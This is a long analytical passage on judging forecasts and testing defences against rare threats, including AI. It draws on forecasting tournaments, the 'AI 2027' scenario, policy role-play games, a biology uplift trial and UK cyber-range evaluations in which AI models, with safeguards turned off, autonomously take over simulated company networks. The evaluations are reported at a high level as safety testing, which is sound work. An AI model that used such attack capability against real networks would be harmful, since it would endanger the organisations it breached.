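Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, none of which happened. Anyone who dismisses every rare disaster will score well until one occurs, so a good record over a few quiet years is weak evidence that a person judges outliers well. The median of many forecasts did better than individual forecasters, but it did not beat the rule that trends continue.

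### What the missed gold medal says about catastrophe

If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 2.3% chance, that alone is weak evidence of poor calibration. Someone who gives that probability to 43 independent events should expect about one of them to happen. Four AI results that all exceeded expectations are harder to attribute to bad luck, even allowing for their common cause. They suggest that forecasters in 2022, especially superforecasters, underestimated how fast AI would improve. A planner who uses an estimate from that time should check what rate of progress the forecasters assumed.

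The results are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. A catastrophe from AI would require capable systems, someone who misuses or loses control of them, and defenses that fail. The medal is evidence only about capability. It gives forecasters a reason to raise their estimates if they thought catastrophe unlikely because AI would improve slowly, but almost no reason if they were counting on people to contain the damage.

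The Institute also checked whether the people with the best short-run scores held particular views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can cite their short-run record as support. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, so short-run questions are bad at separating the two camps. Four months of discussion also hardly changed anyone's views.

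Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will not tell us much about whose forecasts were better. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. If none happens by then, the evidence will favor the superforecasters by 0.91/0.80, or about 1.1 to 1.

A more useful test comes in 2030, with a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, so if he does, that would favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. But Hadshar notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five AI experts answered, and cautions that there is little evidence on whether superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike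 those in the past.

Planners can check some forecasts before the outcomes are known by looking for contradictions. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but the group gave only 3% for the same growth by 2100. As in the conjunction fallacy, the narrower event got the higher probability. The AI experts' answers were further apart, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Nobody should rely heavily on either number in such a pair, because the contradiction doesn't show which one is wrong.

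As another substitute for outcomes, the Institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Predicting others' forecasts well may be a sign of good judgement, but it measures knowledge of the group, and most of the group was wrong about the Olympiad.

### Scenarios that give no probabilities

Planners cannot score a scenario that has no probability, but they can still compare parts of it with what happened. They can check its mechanism (whether each step causes the next), its preconditions (what must already be true for it to begin) and the order of its events.

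The futures from the 2017 threatcasting workshop are set in 2027, so it is too early to say that any of them failed to happen. In one, which Johnson and colleagues retell as "The Edge of Nothing", Harriet Downs programs AI trading software at Goldman Sachs. A stranger on a train shows her a compromising video of herself and demands that she add code that will make the AI sell millions of shares. The stranger's friends will profit from the crash.

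The mechanism works only if the sales go through before a trading limit stops them, and a market specialist could judge today whether they would. The story also requires that a single programmer can change the software without a second person reviewing the change, and that criminals can obtain embarrassing private information. Criminals could already do that in 2017, and Johnson and colleagues mention the 2015 leak of customer data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Another such leak would therefore not make the story more credible.

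Because the blackmail comes before the tampering, the whistleblower programs that Johnson and colleagues recommend to protect employees from blackmail could stop the plot at that point. If criminals broke into the software directly, the news might still report an AI-driven crash, and the scenario would look like a successful forecast even though the solution had failed.

### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it gives dates and numbers. It describes AI progress from 2025 onwards and ends with a rapid climb in 2027 to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the expected pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

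The individual results were uneven. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025. The score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the best result by mid-2025 was 74.5%. But OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes similar mistakes by respondents to a survey on AI progress in 2025. They expected a score of 88% on the same test by the end of the year, when the actual figure was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Unlike the 2022 tournament, these results don't support the idea that forecasters always underestimate AI.

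The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged and which baseline they are compared with. The 65% figure comes from averaging across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The Project preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. That is a good reason, but it would be more convincing if the Project had chosen the weights before seeing the results. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace in the Project's model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the Project had published with an error.

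Estimates of the starting point can change too. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, which made later progress look slow against the original prediction. The Project conceded that this was arguably too harsh on the scenario.

The descriptive predictions leave more room for judgement. The scenario said that coding AIs would take instructions through the workplace messaging services Slack or Teams. The Project found no especially heavy use of either, but counted the "spirit of the prediction" as correct because AIs were working more independently. It was stricter about a passage on the written rules that developers give their models, calling it an easy prediction that was already true at publication. It also admitted that the race was closer than the story assumed, with a gap of zero to two months between the leading American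 companies instead of three to nine. A smaller lead could affect the rest of the plot, because it gives the leading company less time to slow down for safety.

People who grade their own scenario have a stake in the result. An outsider runs *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, which lists the evidence for and against each prediction and what would change its status. One of its six categories, "Not Yet Testable", is for predictions that it is too early to count as hits or misses.

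### Hindsight, vague matches and forgotten misses

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe after an event that it was predictable. Once an AI has won a gold medal, an earlier forecast that gave the win a 2.3% chance looks foolish, and people easily forget the reasons for it. One reader who returned to a 2022 debate on the subject had lost track of the ideas behind the disagreement. The best protection against this bias is a dated record of probabilities and the reasons for them.

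Vague matching, which counts any similar event as a success, is easy with a theme as broad as "careless destabilization of national security", from the 2017 workshop. To measure the problem, a planner can mix invented predictions with the real ones and have someone grade them without knowing which are which. If 40% of the invented predictions seem to have come true, a 50% success rate for the real ones is weak evidence that the scenario was accurate.

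People also remember hits and forget misses. Suppose each of 22 stories independently has a 10% chance of resembling some real event by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, and people will retell that one. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids this by publishing every result. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. But the forecasts didn't include probabilities, so readers can't tell how difficult they were or whether 33 hits is a good result.

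### Fixing the criteria in advance

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) observes that forecasting tournaments use specific questions that have a deadline and can be settled clearly, while real situations are messier. Even questions that seem clear cause arguments. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. Christiano also stated beforehand how much credit each of them would gain for being closer. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if it happened, because log₂(16/8) is 1, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it did not, because log₂(92/84) is about 0.13.

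The wording was still ambiguous, because Christiano had written of an AI built before the contest and Yudkowsky of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Traders in Manifold's prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, argued over whether a new model that solved the previous year's problems would count. Christiano eventually ruled that only the 2025 contest mattered, but by then people had bet on both readings.

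The rule for planners is to fix the criteria before the event could happen and then to grade every prediction, including the embarrassing ones. The written criteria should include:

- the event, with a place, a deadline and a number where possible
- anything already true, which earns no credit
- the treatment of near misses
- the source that will settle the question, and a grader who did not write the scenario
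- the weight of each prediction and how far each result would change the estimate

In the scenario where AI doctors fail, the forecast event might be a health ministry reporting, by the end of 2027, at least 100 deaths in one country from the same error in a diagnostic AI. If doctors catch such an error before anyone dies, the grader would count it as evidence for the mechanism but not as the event happening.

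## Testing a solution to a threat that has not occurred

People can grade a forecast once its deadline passes, but they have no outcome by which to judge a solution if the threat never occurs. If a port adopts a rule to protect deliveries of detector parts and nobody ever smuggles in a bomb, the rule may have stopped or discouraged an attack, or there may never have been an attacker.

Solutions to outliers are especially hard to judge. If six groups describe the same threat, a planner can check whether one group's solution would also work in the other five stories. With an outlier, there are no other stories to check, so the solution may depend on a detail the group happened to invent. Johnson reprints the workbook behind the story of the misbehaving appliances. Its main character is a warehouse manager, and the first solution on the group's list is to let people override the freight software.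 A group that had written about a port inspector might have started with the scanners.

### The preparedness paradox

When preparations prevent harm, people may conclude that they were unnecessary, which is known as the preparedness paradox. The usual example is the "millennium bug". In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent heavily to correct software that stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or experts had exaggerated the danger. Some countries that did much less also had few failures, but they benefited from corrections that foreign software suppliers had already made.

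Officials may cancel an effective measure because no attacks have occurred, and the seller of a useless measure can cite the same lack of attacks as proof that it works.

Years in which a threat does not occur are weak evidence about whether a measure against it works. Suppose a threat has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and an effective measure would halve that chance. The probability of 20 years without the threat is 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, if the measure works, and 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, if it does nothing. Twenty such years are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the measure works as if it does nothing.

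### How long a direct test would take

A standard formula shows how long someone would have to watch to detect the effect of such a measure:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of years observed with the measure and also the number observed without it. The yearly probability of the threat is p₁ without the measure and p₂ with it. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless measure would appear to make a difference in 5% of such studies. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so 80% of such studies would detect a real change from p₁ to p₂.

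For a measure that halves a 1% threat, p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.005:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.005² ≈ 4,665

The test would take about 4,700 years with the measure and another 4,700 without it. On average, about 23 attacks would occur with the measure and 47 without it. It takes dozens of attacks to tell the two rates apart, so the test takes longer for rarer threats. If a measure halves a small annual risk p₁, the test needs roughly 47/p₁ years in each condition. For a threat with a 0.1% chance each year, that is 47,000 years with the measure and 47,000 without it.

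Watching many places at once shortens the wait. With 100 ports that have the measure and 100 that don't, the test would take 47 years. But this figure is valid only if the ports are independent, and they aren't if they all run the same software. Attackers may also target the ports that lack the measure. The protected ports would then look safer even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, and their advantage would disappear once every port adopted the measure.

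### Testing one link at a time

Nobody can wait that long, but planners can test parts of a threat today:

1. Split the threat into its causal chain.
2. Find the link that the solution should break.
3. Test that link in conditions close to those in the story.
4. Change the story's details and check whether the solution still works.
5. Ask how an adversary who knew about the solution would respond.
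6. List what the solution could make worse.

Testing a link is quick because the testers create the conditions instead of waiting for them. In the published version of the appliance story, two of the port's three scanners fail and inspectors search only a fraction of the containers by hand, so the bomb has a 90% chance of getting through. The group's solutions included other scanning techniques. To test one, the port could hide harmless radioactive sources in containers and count how many the inspectors find.

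If the new technique raises the share they find from 10% to 60%, the formula gives a sample of about 11 containers for each method. The formula is imprecise for samples this small, so a careful port would use several times as many, but the test would still take only days. The bomb's chance of getting through would fall from 90% to 40%. If the other links stayed the same, the probability of the whole plot would fall by 56%.

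The workbook lists four solutions. The tests and problems in this table are suggestions, not part of the workbook.

| Solution | Link it acts on | Possible test | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let people override the freight software | Food takes priority over parts | Send false orders to a copy of the software during a normal shift, and time how long staff take to react | Staff see only a busy day; a dishonest employee uses the override to delay shipments |
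| Give critical goods their own priority lanes | Food takes priority over parts | Repeat the flood of orders with and without the lanes, and compare delivery times | Attackers order goods from the critical class; companies label ordinary goods as critical |
| Hold back new orders when trucks are full | The flood of orders fills the trucks | Raise orders to 2, 10 and 100 times the normal level | Real orders for food and medicine wait behind false ones |
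| Use other scanning techniques | The bomb passes through the port | Hide harmless sources in containers | Inspections slow down; attackers choose another port |

The published story gives a reason to doubt that the override would work. Mike, the supply chain supervisor, realizes that the rush for milk will delay the scanner parts, but he shrugs and goes back to work. The power to override the software would have made no difference, because he did not see the delay as a security problem. The solution therefore depends on someone recognizing the danger in time, a step the group did not list. Another story from the same workshop suggests that people may also lose the ability to do by hand what software normally does for them. In that story, hospitals have handed pain relief over to robots, and when the robots have to be shut off, there are too few trained staff to take over.

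The two versions of the appliance story show why varying the details is useful. In the workbook, the port relies on a single expensive scanner that needs a new infrared camera, and the attackers order baby milk because it takes priority over the camera. In the published version, the port has three scanners and the false orders are for dairy products in general. A priority lane reserved for safety equipment would work in both versions. A rule that ranked goods by their importance to health might fail in the workbook version, because baby milk could still come first. A spare part stored at the port would help in both versions, and also if a snowstorm or a strike caused the delay.

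An adversary can change the details too. The attackers in the published story pay a port worker to tell them when the scanners break down. If priority lanes defeated the trick with the milk, they might pay someone to mislabel the replacement part. Planners can look for such responses by giving a separate team full details of the solution and asking the team to find a way around it. This step is poorly developed for AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organizations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

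A solution can completely break the link it targets and still leave most of the danger. In the earlier example, the appliance route had a 0.24% chance of bringing a dirty bomb into New York, and all the routes together had a 4.2% chance. Even if priority lanes worked perfectly, the other four routes would remain, with a combined chance of 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%. Better scanning would reduce the risk from every route that depends on getting a container past the inspectors.

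### What other evidence can add

A test with hidden sources is a component test, because it measures how well one part works. Planners can also use several other kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | Example for the appliance story | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Hidden sources in containers | How often one part works | It leaves out the other links |
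| Stress test | Freight software under 100 times the normal orders | The load at which a system fails, and how it fails | Testers choose the load and may overlook other ways to fail |
| Tabletop exercise or role-play | Port and freight managers talk through the crisis or act it out | Who would decide what, and who would lack information | Organizers decide what works |
| Near miss | A day when a storm delayed scanner parts | How real people and equipment responded | Nobody was trying to make the response fail |
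| Analogous case | A computer failure at an airline | Whether a similar mechanism has operated before | The cases may differ in an important way |

In the workbook, the group supported its call for human overrides by citing a computer failure at Delta in August 2016, after which, it said, airlines could no longer issue paper tickets or plan flights by hand. This is reasonable evidence that companies lose their manual methods, but it isn't evidence that an override would have saved the port.

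Johnson also describes how hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013 and posted a false report of an attack on the White House. The S&P 500 share index fell by about 1%, briefly wiping out $136 billion in value. The case shows that false information can move a large, partly automated system before anyone checks whether the information is true. It is less useful for judging the harm in the appliance story, because share prices quickly recovered, while a truck already loaded with milk can't immediately go back for a scanner part.

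A component test or stress test usually gives the best evidence about a single step in a solution. Near misses and tabletop exercises are better at revealing steps that nobody thought to test, such as whether a port official knows whom to call at the freight company. A solution that depends on several steps should also be tested as a whole. Suppose staff have an 80% chance of completing each of three steps: noticing the problem, reaching someone with authority and getting the part delivered in time. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.8³, or about 51%. A full drill would show whether the steps tend to fail together. Johnson's report recommends national cyber drills for a related purpose, to build readiness and trust.

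### What role-plays about AI measure

Many proposed solutions to AI threats involve governments and companies, so nobody can test them in a laboratory, and organizers often use role-plays instead. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys ways to study the future of AI and concludes that none can predict it reliably. Avin considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, but says they need to be realistic and based on data.

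The survey led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced the game after 30 early sessions and presented it as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decision points and educate people.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 later games, with almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals, that agreements were hard to reach, and that players very often stole AI models or technical secrets. Companies in the games also tended to stress safety when talking to governments while giving it low priority internally.

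These findings come from structured interviews in which an independent specialist questioned the game's three lead facilitators, who also co-wrote the paper. They are therefore three people's judgements of what recurred, not a count of what happened in each game. The designers also built the game around a race, so players' decisions to race are little evidence of how likely a real race is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical games with and without a particular safety agreement, and they had yet to evaluate how the game affected participants. The games may well have shown players how an agreement could collapse, but they did not measure whether any agreement would make the world safer.

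The research organization RAND runs a series of games called "Day After", in which players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on a national security crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario presents both an immediate crisis and a sign of where AI may be heading. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The two-hour sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per run.

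Other reports in the series cover single scenarios. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

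The exercises in RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* can show what officials would recommend under time pressure and what information they would ask for. But no virus spreads during the session, so nobody can observe whether the recommended response slows it. The games therefore help to "test strategies", as the paper states, only in a limited sense. If all ten groups recommended the same response, that would show agreement among people who had read the same scenario, but they could all be wrong.

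Organizers could get stronger evidence by giving half the groups a new warning procedure and comparing how many groups with and without it identify the cause of the crisis within an hour. To detect a rise in that share from 30% to 70%, they would need about 21 groups of each kind, by the earlier formula. RAND's first 52 runs would have been enough in total, but they were spread over nine scenarios, with fewer than six runs each on average. The comparison would still measure only the players' decisions, not the effects of those decisions outside the room.

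### A trial of one link: novices in a laboratory

Researchers can sometimes test one step in an AI scenario by having people do real tasks. For example, many scenarios about biological weapons assume that AI will give untrained people practical laboratory skills. Blocking this help is one solution, and its value depends on how much AI improves those skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The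 staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There was no statistically significant difference on any single task either. The AI group's largest apparent advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

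Only nine people completed the core tasks, so this null result doesn't show that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a rate more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

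Specialists and superforecasters in a related survey had also expected more, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI's scores on standard tests, but those in this survey overestimated its practical help. A model's good test scores may be a poor guide to what a beginner can do with it in a laboratory.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than the main comparison, which the researchers had specified in advance.

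The trial left other links untested. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials or set one up. They also did the tasks separately rather than as parts of a complete project. The results do not cover trained biologists or later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial measures how much help a block could remove, but does not test whether a block would work. A block on AI alone would also miss YouTube, which both groups rated as more helpful than any single AI model.

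### How quickly a reassuring result can expire

Many plans assume that a well-secured network will keep out an attacker who uses AI. In the published appliance story, for example, the attackers enter the supply chain system through a small business in New Jersey, so a planner might propose better security for small suppliers. Whether that would work depends on the attackers' abilities, which can change within months.

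The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The weak defenses could still have reassured a reader.

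The Institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, so a planner who had tested only that model might have concluded that such a network was safe from AI working alone. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives an estimated computing cost of $50 for the quickest run.

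The test shows that it is no longer safe to rely on strong security controls alone. It does not show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, because the Institute had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave Astra a head start. It also does not show whether alert defenders would have stopped the attack.

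Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the Institute had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer". A reassuring result on one test also may not apply to another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in the most difficult category, "Elite". The tests differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who had read only Irregular's evaluation would have underestimated what the model could do on Zero Energy.

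Planners can estimate how long a safety margin will last. The Institute tracks the security tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

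Suppose a link requires a task that takes an expert eight hours, and the best model can manage tasks that take an expert two. That length would have to double twice to reach eight hours, which would take 16 months at the older rate but 9.4 months at the newer one. At the newer rate, a plan reviewed once a year could be out of date before the next review. Such trends can speed up or slow down, so it is safer to repeat the test whenever a developer releases a clearly stronger model.

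### How to report the result

Planners should say how far anyone has tested a solution, and use the same definitions each time:

- Tested: people have tried every link that the solution relies on, in conditions close to the scenario, and someone has seriously tried to defeat it.
- Partly tested: people have tried at least one of those links, or have tried them only in easier conditions.
- Untested: the case for the solution rests on reasoning, expert opinion, analogies or role-play.

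Even "tested" does not mean that the solution would prevent the threat, since an attacker may find another route. The label therefore needs a few sentences of explanation, which can follow a fixed form:

"[Solution] is [tested, partly tested or untested] against [threat]. It acts on [link]. On [date], [who] tested [what] under [conditions] and found [result]. Nobody has yet tested [remaining links]. The test is due again by [date], or sooner if [change]."

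With invented results, the entry for the priority lanes might read:

"Priority lanes, which are meant to reduce delays to scanner parts, have been partly tested against a flood of false orders. In March 2027, the freight company sent ten times the normal number of orders through a copy of its software, 40 times with the lanes and 40 without. Parts were late in 4 of the runs with the lanes and 31 of the runs without. Nobody has yet tested false orders for goods in the critical class. The test is due to be repeated by March 2028, or sooner if the company changes its software."

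## Dividing attention between likely threats and outliers

A threat with a 1% chance of occurring each year has less than a 10% chance of occurring in a decade, so an organization that ignores it will probably not be harmed in that time. But if an organization ignores 100 such threats and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If 100 independent threats each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 63%. If all 100 threats came from one software flaw, that chance would be only 1%, but all 100 disasters would happen in the same year. The average is one disaster a year in both cases.

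Preparing for each threat separately is unaffordable. If each of 100 threats needed its own $2 billion measure, the total would be $200 billion. And measures that are each worth their price may not be worth buying together. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example of two catastrophes that would each halve a society's future consumption. Facing both, people would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to avert one. If averting each costs 35%, each measure looks worthwhile on its own, but paying for both leaves people with 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, of their consumption. On the paper's welfare scale, averting neither scores −5, averting both −4.73, and averting only one −4.62, the best result.

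This effect matters when measures are large compared with the economy, or small but very numerous. Dealing with the worst catastrophe first doesn't solve the problem. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the best plan is to avert two of three catastrophes and leave the one that would be the best choice if only one could be averted.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary guidance on AI risk, has called for "managing the aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects" of AI systems (quoted in Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, 2022). The most common tool for setting priorities is badly suited to managing rare threats in aggregate.

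### What a risk matrix does to an outlier

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Analysts rate a threat on both, find the cell where the ratings meet and read off a priority, usually marked green, yellow or red. The method is quick and needs little data.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Two people may also give the same risk opposite ratings, because rating the severity of an uncertain event takes judgement. Cox concludes that the ratings are not a sound basis for allocating money.

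Outliers usually belong in the cell for low likelihood and high impact, where the difficulties are greatest. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix can meet Cox's three conditions for coloring cells only if the whole row for the lowest likelihood is green, whatever the impact. The conditions are that every red threat should be a larger risk than every green one, a small change in a rating should not move a threat straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same color as far as possible.

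The reason is that threats of equal risk lie on a curve where likelihood times impact is constant. If the risk is small enough, the curve starts in the green cell for unlikely, minor threats and runs through every other cell in the lowest row. Each of those cells therefore contains some threats with the same risk as threats in the green cell, so none of them can be red. The other two conditions rule out yellow.

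The proof assumes that impact has a maximum, which limits how large a risk in the lowest row can be, but losses from an outlier may have no obvious maximum. A cell labeled "over $10 billion" can hold both a $20 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss. If the cell is green, analysts may neglect the $1 trillion loss, and if it is red, every far-fetched disaster scenario becomes a priority.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example of a rare, large loss that scores too low. A car leaks half a liter of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 liters every six months. On four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane scores 4 and 1. Multiplying each pair of scores gives the car 6 and the plane 4, although the plane leaks more. Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 liters a year, half the plane's 200, but half a liter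 a week is only 26 liters a year. The correct figure strengthens the example, because the plane leaks almost eight times as much as the car.

Such errors are most likely when severe events are rare and minor ones are common, as is usually the case. Suppose likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as "high", and the two add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with an impact of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 has a risk of 0.035, but analysts rate it "medium" because its impact is high. They rate a hazard with an impact of 0.4 and a likelihood of 0.35 "low", although its risk of 0.14 is four times as large. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, because choosing at random would give better results.

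Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood. The more severe infections were rarer, but the matrix still separated the larger risks from the smaller ones. The researchers found reversed rankings only after they added hypothetical hazards that followed the same pattern. They also found that the "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They advise using a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them, which is reasonable for familiar hazards with good records.

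Outliers rarely have such records, and analysts often cannot say which cell one belongs in. Krisper points out that a matrix cannot show an estimate that spans several categories. People also avoid the ends of a scale, so they may rate an extreme threat as moderate. Analysts cannot add up the results either. Vatanpour and colleagues cite an international standard's warning that no number of "low" risks is equivalent to a "medium" one. A matrix with 100 threats in green cells therefore does not show the 63% chance that at least one of them will happen this year.

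### Ranking three threats by expected loss

Multiplying actual probabilities by actual losses avoids some of these problems. In this invented example, threats A and B are well understood. Threat C is an outlier, and experts' estimates of its probability differ by a factor of 100.

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
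| B | 1% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| C, lowest estimate | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $0.1 billion |
| C, highest estimate | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

C ranks last on the lowest estimate and first on the highest. Its expected loss exceeds A's when its probability is above 0.02%, and B's when it is above 0.05%. A planner can therefore rank C first without a precise figure, given good reason to think that its probability is above 0.05%.

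A ranking by expected loss still doesn't show where money would do the most good. Suppose a $10 million measure would halve the risk from A, saving $100 million a year on average, or $10 for every dollar spent. If halving the risk from C costs $2 billion, the return is $2.50 per dollar even on the highest estimate. The measure against A should come first, although C may be the greater danger.

### What it is worth to find out more

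Suppose the $2 billion measure halves the risk from C for one year, and the planner thinks the two estimates of C's probability are equally likely to be right. If the true chance is 1%, the measure prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, for a net gain of $3 billion. If the true chance is 0.01%, it prevents an expected loss of $0.05 billion, for a net loss of $1.95 billion.

| Plan | Gain if the chance is 0.01% | Gain if the chance is 1% | Average gain |
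|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act now | −$1.95 billion | $3 billion | $0.525 billion |
| Learn the true chance, then decide | 0 | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |

Acting now is better than doing nothing. But learning the true probability first adds $0.975 billion, because the planner can then avoid buying the measure when it isn't worth its price. That is the most anyone should pay for a study of C before this decision.

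Real studies make mistakes, and one that picks the right estimate 80% of the time is worth about $0.48 billion. Below about 61%, a study is worth nothing, because the planner should buy the measure whatever the result.

The even odds are an assumption too. People who know nothing about the probabilities often treat the possibilities as equally likely, which the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) calls essentially arbitrary in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If the high estimate has only a 10% chance of being right, acting now loses $1.455 billion on average, and perfect information is worth $0.3 billion. Acting now pays on average only if that chance is above about 39%. Information is worth most near that point, where the planner has the least reason to prefer either choice.

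Studies also take time. If the measure costs $2 billion whenever it starts but protects only until the end of the year, even a perfect study is worse than acting at once if it takes longer than about 20 weeks.

A planner can often act and study at the same time. Suppose a perfect study takes a year, and C will remain a threat for ten. Buying the measure every year without studying gains $5.25 billion on average. Waiting for the result, then buying the measure each year only if the chance is 1%, gains $13.5 billion. Also buying it during the year of the study raises the gain to about $14 billion.

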